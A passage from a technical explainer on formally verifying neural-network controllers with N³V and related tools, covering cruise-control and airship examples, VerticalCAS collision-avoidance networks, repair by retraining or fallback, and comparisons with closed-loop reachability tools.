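nnenum, the verifier inside N³V, came sixth. It still does well on small networks with few inputs. The competition includes 186 queries about ACAS Xu networks with 300 units each, and nnenum solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per query, as did α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When researchers first published these queries, some took days and others never finished. On a benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 units, however, nnenum solved only 13 percent of the queries and α,β-CROWN solved 85 percent.

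One competition benchmark, cersyve, resembles the cruise-control problem more closely. It tests safety certificates with two to six inputs that must hold on an entire bounded state space. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 queries, NeuralSAT 10 and PyRAT 8. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, so these results show that current tools can prove global properties of small networks, but not how large a network they can handle.

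*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) again includes results for vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, on a benchmark that tests local robustness.

Mosaic could benefit from the faster verifiers because it works with any complete tool for linear queries. But it needs a list of all counterexample regions, and most tools stop after finding one counterexample. Teuber and colleagues describe a loop that gets around this by determining the linear region around the counterexample, excluding it from the query and running the tool again. The original larger cruise-control network had 1,889 regions with false alarms alone, even with the coarse bounds, so the loop would have to run the verifier at least that many times, and a faster verifier would not necessarily make N³V faster.

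The bounds in the first step could also improve. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) presents a newer way to bound nonlinear functions, which outperformed a verifier based on OVERT on control benchmarks. Those benchmarks involve computing reachable states, so the method's effect on Mosaic is unknown.

### Nonlinear specifications in other tools

The competition format still has no direct way to state a specification like the one for the car. Some benchmark developers get around this by moving the nonlinear part into the network. In one benchmark, the network predicts settings for a power grid, and the developers added a second part that uses squares, sines and cosines to compute how badly a prediction violates the physical constraints. The specification then needs only a linear condition that limits this one output.

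An engineer could do the same for the car by adding layers that compute the margin before and after one control cycle. The specification would then be that the second output is positive whenever the first is, though the complete specification would also need the condition on changes of direction. α,β-CROWN can handle many nonlinear functions inside a network, so it might check this version without Mosaic. Teuber and colleagues did not test this approach.

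A verifier that works with approximate bounds would probably have trouble near the edge of the invariant, where the safety margin approaches zero and even full braking only keeps it constant. The verifier would keep splitting this region into smaller boxes without reaching a decision. The engineer could exclude a thin strip along the edge, but then the proof would no longer cover every state in the invariant. Mosaic doesn't have this problem because its last step uses the exact polynomials.

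Another option is to approximate the physics with a ReLU network, as the α,β-CROWN team did for a drone benchmark. Everything the verifier analyzes is then piecewise linear. But the proof is about the approximation, and it applies to the original equations only if someone also proves a bound on the approximation error.

Researchers have also built bound propagation into tools for closed-loop reachability. Shen and Chou (2026) point out in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that methods such as CROWN scale to large networks but were designed mainly for static checks, without continuous motion. This is not a disadvantage for VerSAILLE, which needs only a static check of the network.

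## Using counterexamples to repair or restrict the network

N³V reports "safe" if the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant and lies within the checked ranges. The soundness theorem then applies, so a car that starts in such a state and stays within the ranges never crashes, however long the trip lasts. The theorem treats the network as a function of exact real numbers. It therefore ignores a real processor's rounding errors, as Teuber (2025) points out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*.

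An "unsafe" verdict means that the network chooses an action outside the envelope in at least one of these states. That action may lead to a crash, but the envelope may also be stricter than necessary, or the car may never reach that state on an actual trip. The engineer has to find out which is the case, because each calls for a different repair.

### Telling a crash from a harmless violation

The cruise-control envelope rejects only unsafe actions, and the safety claim covers trips that start anywhere in the invariant. A single violation therefore makes the claim false for the network.

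Envelopes for more realistic systems may have to be more cautious. The highway model by Prebet and colleagues allows the reaction time and the brake force to vary during the trip. For a car driving behind another, Prebet and colleagues require this condition at the start:

x_e + v_e²/(2B_min) + L ≤ x_o + v_o²/(2B_max)

Here x_e and v_e are the position and speed of the controlled car, x_o and v_o are those of the car in front, and L allows for the length of a car. The condition combines the weakest braking of the controlled car with the strongest braking of the car in front. Suppose both drive at 30 metres per second, the controlled car is only guaranteed to brake at 5 m/s², and the car in front may brake at 10 m/s². The gap must then be at least 90 − 45 = 45 metres. A network that lets the gap shrink to 30 metres breaks this condition. It causes no crash in a simulation where both cars start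 braking together at 8 m/s², but it could if their brakes differed as much as the model allows.

Simulation is the obvious way to investigate a violation. Teuber and colleagues found the crash from near p = 5 and v = −25 by sampling starting states from the regions that N³V reported for their larger cruise-control network. For a system with a more cautious envelope, the engineer can first compute the state after one cycle. If that state still satisfies the invariant and nothing unsafe happened during the cycle, the envelope rejected a harmless action. Otherwise the simulation has to continue. A crash shows that the network is unsafe from that starting state, but a simulation without a crash is inconclusive because it covers only one of the many runs that the model allows.

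Suppose a network brakes at 20 in the state p = 5, v = −25, where the envelope requires more than 21.6. After 0.05 seconds the margin is still 179, and full braking from then on prevents the crash. After 0.1 seconds the margin is −9, and full braking no longer prevents it. A simulation with a decision every 0.05 seconds could therefore miss the danger. The simulation must also check the distance to the front car throughout each cycle, since the car can touch the front car and move away again before the next decision.

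Whether a trip reaches a bad state also depends on where it starts. Consider a controller that brakes at full strength whenever the car is closing in from a distance of more than 10, and coasts otherwise. The car coasts into the front car if it starts at p = 5 and v = −25. If it starts at p = 50 and v = −60, it brakes to a relative standstill at a distance of 32, far from the states where the controller fails.

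Proving such a controller safe requires a stronger invariant, although simulating many ordinary trips would suggest that it is safe in practice. In this case, a suitable invariant is easy to find. Full braking keeps the margin constant, and with a margin above 2000 the car never gets closer than 10. The engineer can therefore replace p with p − 10 in the invariant and the monitor. This is equivalent to placing an imaginary obstacle 10 behind the front car, so the old dL proof still applies, and the controller satisfies the new specification. But the guarantee covers only trips that start with a margin above 2000.

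### Retraining the cruise-control network

Teuber and colleagues trained their cruise-control networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The network drives in a simulation and receives rewards, and PPO adjusts its weights in small steps to make actions that earned high rewards more likely.

The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs. Testing 100 random inputs would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these failures. But N³V produced a complete list of the regions where the network fails, and Teuber and colleagues used this list to train it further. They started about 13 percent of the new simulated trips inside these regions, the share that had worked best among those they tried.

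After two rounds, the network was safe except at very small distances, with p between 0 and 0.08 and v between −2 and 0.1. N³V certified it everywhere else within the checked ranges.

Retraining does not guarantee a safe network. PPO improves the average reward, and a change to the weights that corrects the output in one region can make it wrong in another, so the engineer must check the whole network again after every round. This takes a few minutes for cruise control, but retraining becomes much slower when each check takes hours. The evidence that retraining works is also thin because it comes from a single network. Teuber and colleagues do not report whether the retrained network still follows the front car as well as the original did. A network can become safer simply by braking more often, and the verifier would not flag this as a fault.

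### A fallback controller for the remaining states

A start chosen uniformly at random from the area that satisfies the invariant would land in the remaining corner only about once in 120,000 attempts. But the cars are almost touching there, so the network has to brake hard even at low speeds. At p = 0.05 and v = −2, for example, the envelope permits only accelerations above 40.

Teuber and colleagues suggest leaving these states to an emergency-braking controller. If the car is in the corner when a decision is due, this controller overrides the network and brakes at 100. The envelope always permits full braking, so the combined controller takes a permitted action in every state of the invariant.

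No new dL proof is necessary. The general version of the soundness theorem applies to any controller whose behaviour a formula can describe, as long as the formula gives at least one output for every input. For the combined controller, the formula is

(corner ∧ a⁺ = 100) ∨ (¬corner ∧ κ)

where κ describes the network, as before. Switching between the two controllers can't break the guarantee, because the induction only requires each decision to be permitted and it doesn't matter which controller made it. One braking decision is also enough to get out of the corner if it lasts for a full cycle. It raises v by 10, so a car that was closing in at a speed of 2 moves away at a speed of 8.

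In a comparison with other tools, Teuber and colleagues list cruise control as safe on 100.000 percent of the state space, but this does not hold for the network alone. The listed running time, 124 seconds, is for the retrained network, which they certify only outside the corner. Elsewhere they list a separate cruise-control query labelled "Fallback", so the figure probably assumes that the fallback emergency brake handles the corner. Rounding could also explain it, because the corner covers only about 0.0004 percent of the full ranges of p and v. It should be possible to tell which explanation is right from the logs in the software release, *samysweb/NCubeV* (2024).

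A fallback has few drawbacks if the bad regions are small and one simple action is always safe. If the engineer had added a fallback to the original network instead of retraining it, the car would have braked at full strength for about 3 percent of all inputs, which passengers would notice. Some systems have no single safe action. The robot in the corridor, for example, has to move left and then turn down at the right moment, so its fallback controller would need its own plan and a proof that the plan is safe.

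### The airship that never crashed in testing

In a second experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. They started from a model by Platzer in which the wind is an opponent in a game. They rewrote the model's safety claim in dL and proved it for every sequence of gusts that the model allows.

The gusts were uniformly random during training. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew for 30,000 evaluation steps without a crash, and Teuber and colleagues expected it to be safe or nearly safe. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space for obstacles with a circumference of 40.

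The two results are compatible because the network's mistakes matter only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces. Suppose a crash required ten gusts in a row from the worst tenth of all possible gusts. Independent random gusts would produce this once in ten billion sequences, so it would probably never occur in training or evaluation. Real gusts are not independent, and wind often keeps pushing in the same direction for a while. A harmful sequence could therefore be much more common outdoors than in the simulation.

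Because each Z3 check was limited to four seconds, the list of regions probably includes some false alarms besides the 72 regions with confirmed violations. "Large parts of the input space" therefore refers to potential violations, and the confirmed ones may cover much less. A confirmed violation shows only that the network left the envelope, and Teuber and colleagues don't describe a simulated crash of the airship.

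Finding a crash would require starting in one of the 72 regions and searching for a harmful sequence of gusts, since random gusts would probably miss it again. Retraining with the cruise-control recipe would start the airship in the right places, but it would still meet mostly harmless wind, so the training would also have to include gusts chosen to push it towards the obstacle. A fallback controller would have to cover the undecided regions as well as the 72 confirmed ones, because any undecided region might also contain a violation.

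### Narrowing the operating range

An engineer can also restrict the situations in which the network has control, as with the imaginary obstacle at a distance of 10. The obstacle reduces the usable space, because the car can no longer follow at distances below 10, but the proof shows that the car never enters the excluded states.

Excluding them with the range test instead would be a mistake. Suppose the engineer sets the lower limit for p to 0.08 to remove the corner where the retrained network fails. The model then discards every run in which the car gets closer than 0.08, including every run that ends in a crash. The claim that p stays above zero becomes true for any network, even one that always accelerates towards the front car. N³V would still check the network's decisions at larger distances, but the final guarantee would not cover what happens after the car crosses the limit.

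The original lower limit of zero does not have this problem. A crashing car passes through p = 0, which is within the range and violates p > 0, so the model still contains the crash.

### Widening the envelope

If simulations show that the envelope rejects harmless actions, the engineer can look for a more permissive envelope. This leaves the network unchanged, but it usually requires a new dL proof and another check of the network. For the cruise-control car, this search would not help as long as B and T stay the same.

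However, the proof holds for every positive T, so faster hardware gives a wider envelope without a new proof. At p = 5 and v = −25, halving the cycle to 0.05 seconds lowers the limit from 21.6 to −43.7, so the envelope permits coasting and moderate acceleration towards the front car. The engineer still has to recheck the network, and the hardware must deliver a decision at least every 0.05 seconds.

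Similarly, the engineer of the highway car could fit better brakes and raise B_min. Raising it from 5 to 6 m/s² would reduce the required gap at 30 m/s from 45 to 30 metres. Raising B_min without improving the brakes would also make a "safe" verdict easier to obtain, but it would make the car more dangerous.

### Training with the monitor

All these repairs start with a network that has already failed, but the monitor ζc is available before training and can also help to prevent violations. Teuber and colleagues mention shielding, which uses the monitor during training so that the network learns to conform to it with some probability. They did not use shielding for their own networks.

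The simplest form of shielding replaces every forbidden action during training with a permitted one. The simulated car then never crashes, but if the network loses no reward when the shield corrects it, training does not discourage forbidden actions. The network may then fail the check once the shield is removed. Training should therefore also penalise each correction.

The penalty can be more precise than a fixed deduction because the monitor measures how wrong an action is. At p = 5 and v = −25, for example, an action of a = 20 leaves a margin of −9 after a full cycle. Near this action, the margin grows by 5.6 for each additional unit of a, so the network should brake harder by about 1.6, which brings a almost exactly to the limit of 21.6. An ordinary reward for avoiding crashes would register the failure only later, without identifying which action caused it. The complete penalty would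 also need a term for condition R, to catch collisions within a cycle.

A penalty only affects the states that the network visits in training, so the final check remains necessary. How well such training works matters for the whole method, because Teuber and colleagues identify the shortage of neural-network controllers that are safe for an unlimited time as the current bottleneck in applying it to further systems. A faster verifier would only find violations sooner, which would not remove that bottleneck.

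## Applying the method to aircraft collision avoidance

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. Other researchers designed the networks, and the control envelope comes from an earlier dL proof about a real system.

### ACAS X and the near mid-air collision

In the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing TCAS, an onboard system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. ACAS X is its successor. ACAS Xu, which the first section described, is the version for unmanned aircraft and commands turns. ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, only tells the pilot whether to climb or descend. ACAS Xa has become an international standard, as Julian and Kochenderfer noted in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

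ACAS X has to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs) between the aircraft that carries it, called the ownship, and another aircraft, called the intruder. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) gives the standard definition of an NMAC as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically. Teuber and colleagues print "or" instead of "and", which must be a slip, because two aircraft at the same altitude would then be in an NMAC however far apart they were.

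ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of scores. Its designers computed the table by giving a near mid-air collision (NMAC) a large penalty and every advisory a small one, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. The advice is a compromise, so it's not obvious that it is always safe.

### The networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, built a simplified open-source system called VerticalCAS, loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa. It is not the system that flies on real aircraft. VerticalCAS has nine advisories:

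| Advisory | Required vertical rate | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | any | none |
| Do not climb / do not descend | at most 0 / at least 0 | g/4 |
| Descend / climb | at least 1,500 ft/min | g/4 |
| Strengthen descent / climb to 1,500 | at least 1,500 ft/min | g/3 |
| Strengthen descent / climb to 2,500 | at least 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

The previous advisory limits which advisories the system can issue next. For example, it can't issue an advisory for 2,500 ft/min straight after "clear of conflict". The system also uses the "strengthen" advisories for reversals, so "strengthen descent to 1,500" can follow a climb advisory.

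There are nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each has six layers of 45 ReLU units. Their inputs are the intruder's height h relative to the ownship, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and τ, the time until the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet. Each network outputs one score per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

### An envelope made of safe regions

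The ACAS X table divides the state space into more than 29 million regions, too many for Jeannin and colleagues to verify directly. They instead worked out the states in which each advisory is safe and proved this in KeYmaera X. The resulting control envelope applies to any system that issues this kind of advice.

Their simplest model describes an advisory by a direction w, which is 1 for climbing and −1 for descending, and a target rate v_target. The aircraft approach each other head-on. With r for the horizontal distance, r_v for the closing speed and v for the ownship's vertical speed, one round of the loop is

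(?true ∪ (w := −1 ∪ w := 1); v_target := ∗; ?L); a := ∗; {r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a & C}

The system either keeps its current advisory or chooses a new one that passes the test L. The pilot then chooses any acceleration a. The evolution domain C requires the pilot to comply, so the ownship must either have reached the target rate or be accelerating towards it with at least the minimum acceleration. If neither holds, the model contains no motion, so the proof doesn't cover pilots who ignore the advice.

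This model has no cycle time T. The cruise-control envelope permits an action if the car can still brake one cycle later, while L permits an advisory only if keeping it indefinitely would prevent an NMAC. The current advisory therefore always remains permitted.

To derive L for a climb, Jeannin and colleagues consider the laziest pilot who still complies. This pilot accelerates at exactly a_min, the minimum from the table, and then holds exactly v_target. After t seconds, the ownship has gained

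- vt + a_min·t²/2 before it reaches the target rate
- v_target·t − (v_target − v)²/(2a_min) afterwards

Every other compliant pilot flies at or above this path. The climb is therefore safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

Suppose the ownship is in level flight and so is the intruder. A climb at 1,500 ft/min is 25 ft/s, and g/4 is about 8 ft/s². The pilot needs 3.1 seconds to reach the target rate, which costs 39 feet compared with climbing at the full rate from the start. After 20 seconds the ownship is 500 − 39 = 461 feet higher, so the climb is safe if the intruder is less than 361 feet above the ownship's present altitude. The limits for other times are:

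| τ | Climbing is safe if h is | Descending is safe if h is |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | below 861 ft | above −861 ft |
| 20 s | below 361 ft | above −361 ft |
| 10 s | below 111 ft | above −111 ft |
| 6 s | below 11 ft | above −11 ft |

Long before the encounter, both advisories are safe for most intruders near the ownship's altitude. With six seconds left, both are safe only within a 22-foot range of intruder altitudes.

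The definition of L quantifies over all future times, which keeps the proof simple. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out that such a formula is too slow to evaluate in a real aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived an equivalent quantifier-free formula with six cases and proved the equivalence in KeYmaera X. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that generates the quantifier-free formula automatically.

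Jeannin and colleagues also extended the model to pilots who react late. ACAS X allows pilots five seconds to react to a first advisory and three to react to a strengthened one. During the delay, the ownship might accelerate in the wrong direction, typically at up to g/2. In the example with τ = 20, a five-second delay changes the limit for a safe climb from 361 feet above the ownship to 617 feet below it. Teuber and colleagues used the simplest model, in which the pilot reacts immediately.

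### Unsafe advice in the original system

Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice of an actual version of ACAS X and found states where the two conflicted. Teuber and colleagues cite this work as showing that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

Many of the early conflicts were harmless, however. When the aircraft are still far apart, ACAS X often starts with "clear of conflict" or a mild advisory such as "do not climb", and follows up with a stronger one if necessary. The first advisory would not prevent an NMAC on its own, so it violates L. The ACAS X designers regarded these cases as false alarms. In response, Jeannin and colleagues introduced a more permissive notion, calling an advisory *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

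Teuber and colleagues used the first envelope, based on L. A violation in their results therefore means the advisory would not be safe if the pilot followed it for the rest of the encounter. Later advisories could still correct some of these violations.

### From scores to a query

For cruise control, the monitor constrains a number that the network outputs. Here the network outputs scores, and only the position of the highest one matters. The network violates the specification if the state satisfies the invariant and, for some advisory i,

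score_i ≥ score_j for every other j, and L is false for advisory i

The comparisons between scores are linear, so nnenum can handle them. L contains squares. If the ownship can reach the target rate within τ seconds, for example, L for a climb from the ownship's current vertical speed v is

h < 25τ − (25 − v)²/16.1 − 100

This is the kind of query for which Mosaic was designed.

Teuber and colleagues added one true-or-false condition per advisory for "this score is the highest". This avoided having to sort all nine scores, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways. The queries still had up to 112 different inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep.

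For simplicity, the verification covered only intruders in level flight and never counted "clear of conflict" as a violation. It checked heights up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, ownship vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s in either direction, and τ from 6 to 40 seconds.

### The eight results

Teuber and colleagues checked the networks for all previous advisories except "clear of conflict":

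| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | |
| Descend at 1,500 | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
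| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

N³V spent most of its time listing regions. Checking only whether each network was safe would have taken about 3.4 hours for the six unsafe networks, instead of 27.7. The number of regions is a poor measure of how dangerous a network is, because the regions can be tiny and the table doesn't give their size.

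Of the two safe networks, the one for "do not climb" is the one that needed Mosaic's exact polynomial check.

Teuber and colleagues plot an encounter that ends in an NMAC for each of the six unsafe networks. In five of them, the network reverses the direction of the previous advisory. In the sixth, it repeats "strengthen descent to 2,500", which is puzzling because the published envelope always permits the current advisory to continue. Either the caption is wrong or the model they checked differs from the published one.

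### A reversal six seconds before the encounter

One of the plotted encounters begins after an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The network then advises "strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min", and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs six seconds later.

An example with made-up numbers shows why such a reversal is dangerous. Suppose the ownship is climbing at 25 ft/s, the intruder is in level flight at the same altitude, and τ is 6 seconds. If the ownship keeps climbing, it will be 150 feet above the intruder when they meet, which is safe. If the pilot follows the new advisory and accelerates downwards at g/3, the ownship first rises another 29 feet over 2.3 seconds. It then descends and is 33 feet below the intruder when they meet. The descent would have been safe only if the intruder had been at least 67 feet higher than the ownship at the start.

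VerticalCAS issues new advice every second, so it could still correct this mistake. If it reverses again after two seconds, the ownship passes 107 feet above the intruder. A reversal after three seconds is too late, because the ownship would pass only 53 feet above. This assumes the pilot follows two contradictory instructions within two seconds without delay.

### What the two safe results cover

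Teuber and colleagues use "safe" to mean only that the network's advisories in this scenario, other than "clear of conflict", never lead to a collision if the encounter starts within the invariant.

The invariant in the published envelope requires the current advisory to satisfy L. If the ownship is in level flight and the current advisory is "do not climb", the intruder must be more than 100 feet above the ownship. ACAS X often issues "do not climb" when the intruder isn't that far above and relies on later advisories, so the result doesn't cover those encounters.

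Together, the two results also don't guarantee that the whole system is safe. Suppose the network for "do not climb" advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min. That advisory is safe if the pilot keeps following it. But one second later the network for "descend at 1,500" takes over, which has 49,428 counterexample regions. The induction over all control cycles works only if every network that can take over also passes the check.

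A similar problem arises in the last six seconds before the encounter (τ < 6). VerticalCAS then uses the advisory for τ = 6, which may no longer be safe with less time left. Teuber and colleagues checked only τ ≥ 6.

For intruders that climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues searched part of the input space and found NMACs even for the two networks that are safe in level flight. In one example, the network advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min right after "do not climb". In their examples, they assume that an advised rate is relative to the intruder's vertical speed. They don't report results for the other possible reading, in which the advice refers to the ownship's absolute speed. The two readings are the same in level flight.

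### Other analyses of collision avoidance networks

Julian and colleagues had already checked networks of this design in 2019, using safeable regions and the verifier Reluplex. Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so they replaced the regions' curved boundaries with straight lines and divided the climb rates into 100 narrow ranges. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 produced a counterexample.

About two thirds of these counterexamples were "clear of conflict" advisories. In one of them, a collision is imminent and the network gives no warning. The decision to ignore "clear of conflict" is therefore a serious limitation, even though many such advisories are harmless early in an encounter.

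Julian and colleagues also found unsafe advisories in the two networks that N³V later certified, 117 for "do not climb" and 200 for "do not descend". The results probably differ because the two checks covered different states. Julian and colleagues searched all states in which at least one advisory would have been safeable, many of which the envelope's invariant excludes. Their approximation also enlarged the unsafe regions.

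Their requirement was also too strict in places. Suppose the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the ownship is climbing at 50 ft/s, and τ is 11 seconds. Under condition L, climbing is safe if a level intruder is less than 175.0 feet above, and descending is safe if it is more than 174.7 feet above. The network would have to switch from one to the other within about four inches of altitude. Julian and colleagues found many counterexamples at boundaries like this and concluded that no network could meet the requirement everywhere. They proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable.

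Julian and Kochenderfer instead computed the reachable states of the whole system, including the "clear of conflict" advisory. Their networks were smaller, with five layers of 25 units, and the intruder again flew level. They divided the state space into 653,600 cells, determined every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and followed the possible motions from cell to cell. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached zero and contained no NMAC, so the result holds for unlimited time.

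This proof requires both an upper and a lower limit on the pilot's acceleration. For a climb, the pilot had to stay within 5 ft/s² of 12.2 ft/s². The proof failed with a tolerance of 6 ft/s², though the approximation may have caused the failure. With a three-second pilot delay, the networks kept reversing their advice and near mid-air collisions (NMACs) became reachable, which was fixed by adding a rule against second reversals.

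Bak and Tran analyzed a different set of 45 networks, the ones for horizontal turns in ACAS Xu. They rounded the system's state to a grid before passing it to the network, so they could run the network on every possible input instead of analyzing its layers. This works for networks of any size or type. But a safety proof obtained this way applies only to the system with rounding, and they checked for collisions just once a second.

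Later work has changed the networks or the kind of guarantee. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes networks whose construction ensures that they give only safeable advice, with no loss of accuracy in the collision avoidance example. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses networks based on VerticalCAS and assumes that the aircraft's motion is partly random, so its guarantees are about the probability of a collision.

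The envelope has also improved. Earlier dL models of ACAS X assumed the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) replaces them with a hybrid game in which the intruder's pilot makes independent decisions, and proves new regions safe in KeYmaera X. These regions could serve as a specification for networks that must handle manoeuvring intruders.

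## When to use closed-loop reachability or learned certificates instead

N³V requires a proved control envelope, which many systems don't have. A network can also fail the check even if it is safe in practice. For example, a collision avoidance system may first issue a mild advisory that violates the envelope, then strengthen the advisory in time to avoid a collision. Closed-loop reachability and learned barrier certificates don't need an envelope, because they analyze the network and the physics together.

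### One control cycle in a reachability tool

A reachability tool begins with a set of starting states and repeats the same steps in every control cycle:

1. It computes bounds on the network's output over the whole set.
2. It moves the set along the differential equation for T seconds. The action stays constant during this time and can have any value within the bounds.
3. It checks whether any state along the way is unsafe.
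4. It uses the set at the end of the cycle as the starting set for the next one.

The computed sets usually include some states that the real system can't reach, so if a set contains an unsafe state, the answer is only "unknown".

The extra states add up quickly even for the single-unit controller a = max(0, −2v − p). Suppose p starts between 49 and 51 and v between −61 and −59, and the tool represents every set as a box, with one range per variable. The controller's output over this box is between 67 and 73, so after one cycle of 0.1 seconds the tool puts v between −54.3 and −51.7. That is a spread of 2.6, while the true spread is only 1.8. The tool's range is wider because it allows for a car that closes in at 61 and brakes at 67, although the controller brakes at 71 or more at that speed.

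In reality, faster cars brake harder, so their velocities converge. A box can't express this link between speed and braking, and each cycle starts from a box that is already too large:

| Control cycles | True spread of p | Spread of p in the box | True spread of v | Spread of v in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
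| 10 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 21.2 |

After 14 cycles the box contains negative distances, so the tool can no longer rule out a crash, although the true distance is still at least 8.9 for every car that started in the box.

### Zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

Better representations track how the variables depend on each other. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and parameters, here α and β, that each range between −1 and 1. The starting box becomes p = 50 + α and v = −60 + β. The controller's output is then 70 − α − 2β, and the velocity after one cycle is −53 − 0.1α + 0.8β. This gives the exact spread of the velocity, 1.8.

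Zonotopes lose precision at ReLU units that are active for some states in the set and inactive for others. If a unit's input z ranges from −10 to 30, a zonotope can enclose max(0, z) with the expression 0.75z + 3.75 + 3.75γ, where γ is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. At z = −10 the true output is 0, but the zonotope includes every value from −7.5 to 0. Each such unit adds an error of this kind.

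Star sets, which the tool NNV uses, also have a centre and coefficients, but linear inequalities can restrict the coefficients further. NNV can therefore split a star at z = 0 by adding the condition z ≥ 0 to one part and z ≤ 0 to the other. The result is exact, but the number of stars can double at every undecided unit, so NNV also has a faster approximate mode.

Many tools use Taylor models for physics with curved trajectories. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values and time, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Shen and Chou describe how a tool finds a valid interval. It guesses one, inserts the polynomial and the guess into the integral form of the differential equation, and computes the resulting error. If this error lies inside the guess, the interval is valid and the tool can try to shrink it. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the guess and tries again. The car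 doesn't need a Taylor model because p + vt + at²/2 is already a polynomial.

The main tools combine these representations in different ways:

| Tool | Method for the network | Method for the physics |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | star sets | star sets, or CORA for nonlinear equations |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of coefficients | several set types |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |
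| POLAR | bound propagation | Taylor models |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds from CROWN | Taylor models |
| immrax | linear bounds from CROWN | intervals or polytopes |
| DiffReach | linear bounds from CROWN | simplified Taylor models on graphics processors |

DiffReach, by Shen and Chou, is also differentiable, so a training program can compute how a small change to the network's weights would change the size of the reachable set, and adjust the weights to shrink the set.

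Even with these representations, errors build up over many cycles, because the tools regularly have to replace a complicated set with a simpler one that encloses it, and the added states then spread in the next cycle. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. A tool can reduce it by treating several cycles as a single calculation, but *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) notes that this becomes very difficult over long periods. Its method uses the safety constraints to decide where such refinement is worthwhile.

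Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps, because the bounds on the network are tighter over each piece. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 pieces for the car, which has two variables, and a trillion for a drone with twelve state variables.

### The published comparison on cruise control

Teuber and colleagues compared N³V with four closed-loop tools on their own cruise-control benchmark. They gave the closed-loop tools only a small part of the state space and tried several settings for each:

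| Tool | Settings tried | Share of the state space | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | 711 s | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| N³V | 1 | 100% | 124 s | safe for unlimited time |

NNV's result covers one piece of the state space for a single control cycle. Covering the whole state space for that cycle would take about 11,000 pieces of the same size, and verifying them at 711 seconds each would take three months.

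A proof for one cycle would be enough if it showed that the network preserves the loop invariant. Teuber and colleagues tried to prove this with NNV, but it accepts only sets with flat sides, and the invariant's boundary, p = v²/200, is curved.

The NNV experiment used a set of strips smaller than the invariant and left out all states within a distance ε of the edge, measured in velocity. A larger set with flat sides that enclosed the invariant would have included states outside it, from which even full braking leads to a crash, so the proof would have failed for every network. With strips 0.25 wide, ε = 5 and a step size of 1 for approximating the curve, NNV "verified" the retrained network for distances between 2 and 3. With the same settings it also "verified" the original network, which N³V had already shown to be unsafe.

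For example, when p = 2, the edge of the invariant is at v = −20, so with ε = 5 the check stops at v = −15. The envelope requires a braking action above 34 there, and almost 100 close to v = −20. A network that always brakes at 50 would pass the check and still cause a crash from v = −19. A smaller ε would exclude fewer dangerous states from the check but leave less room for NNV's approximation errors.

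### How much the comparison proves

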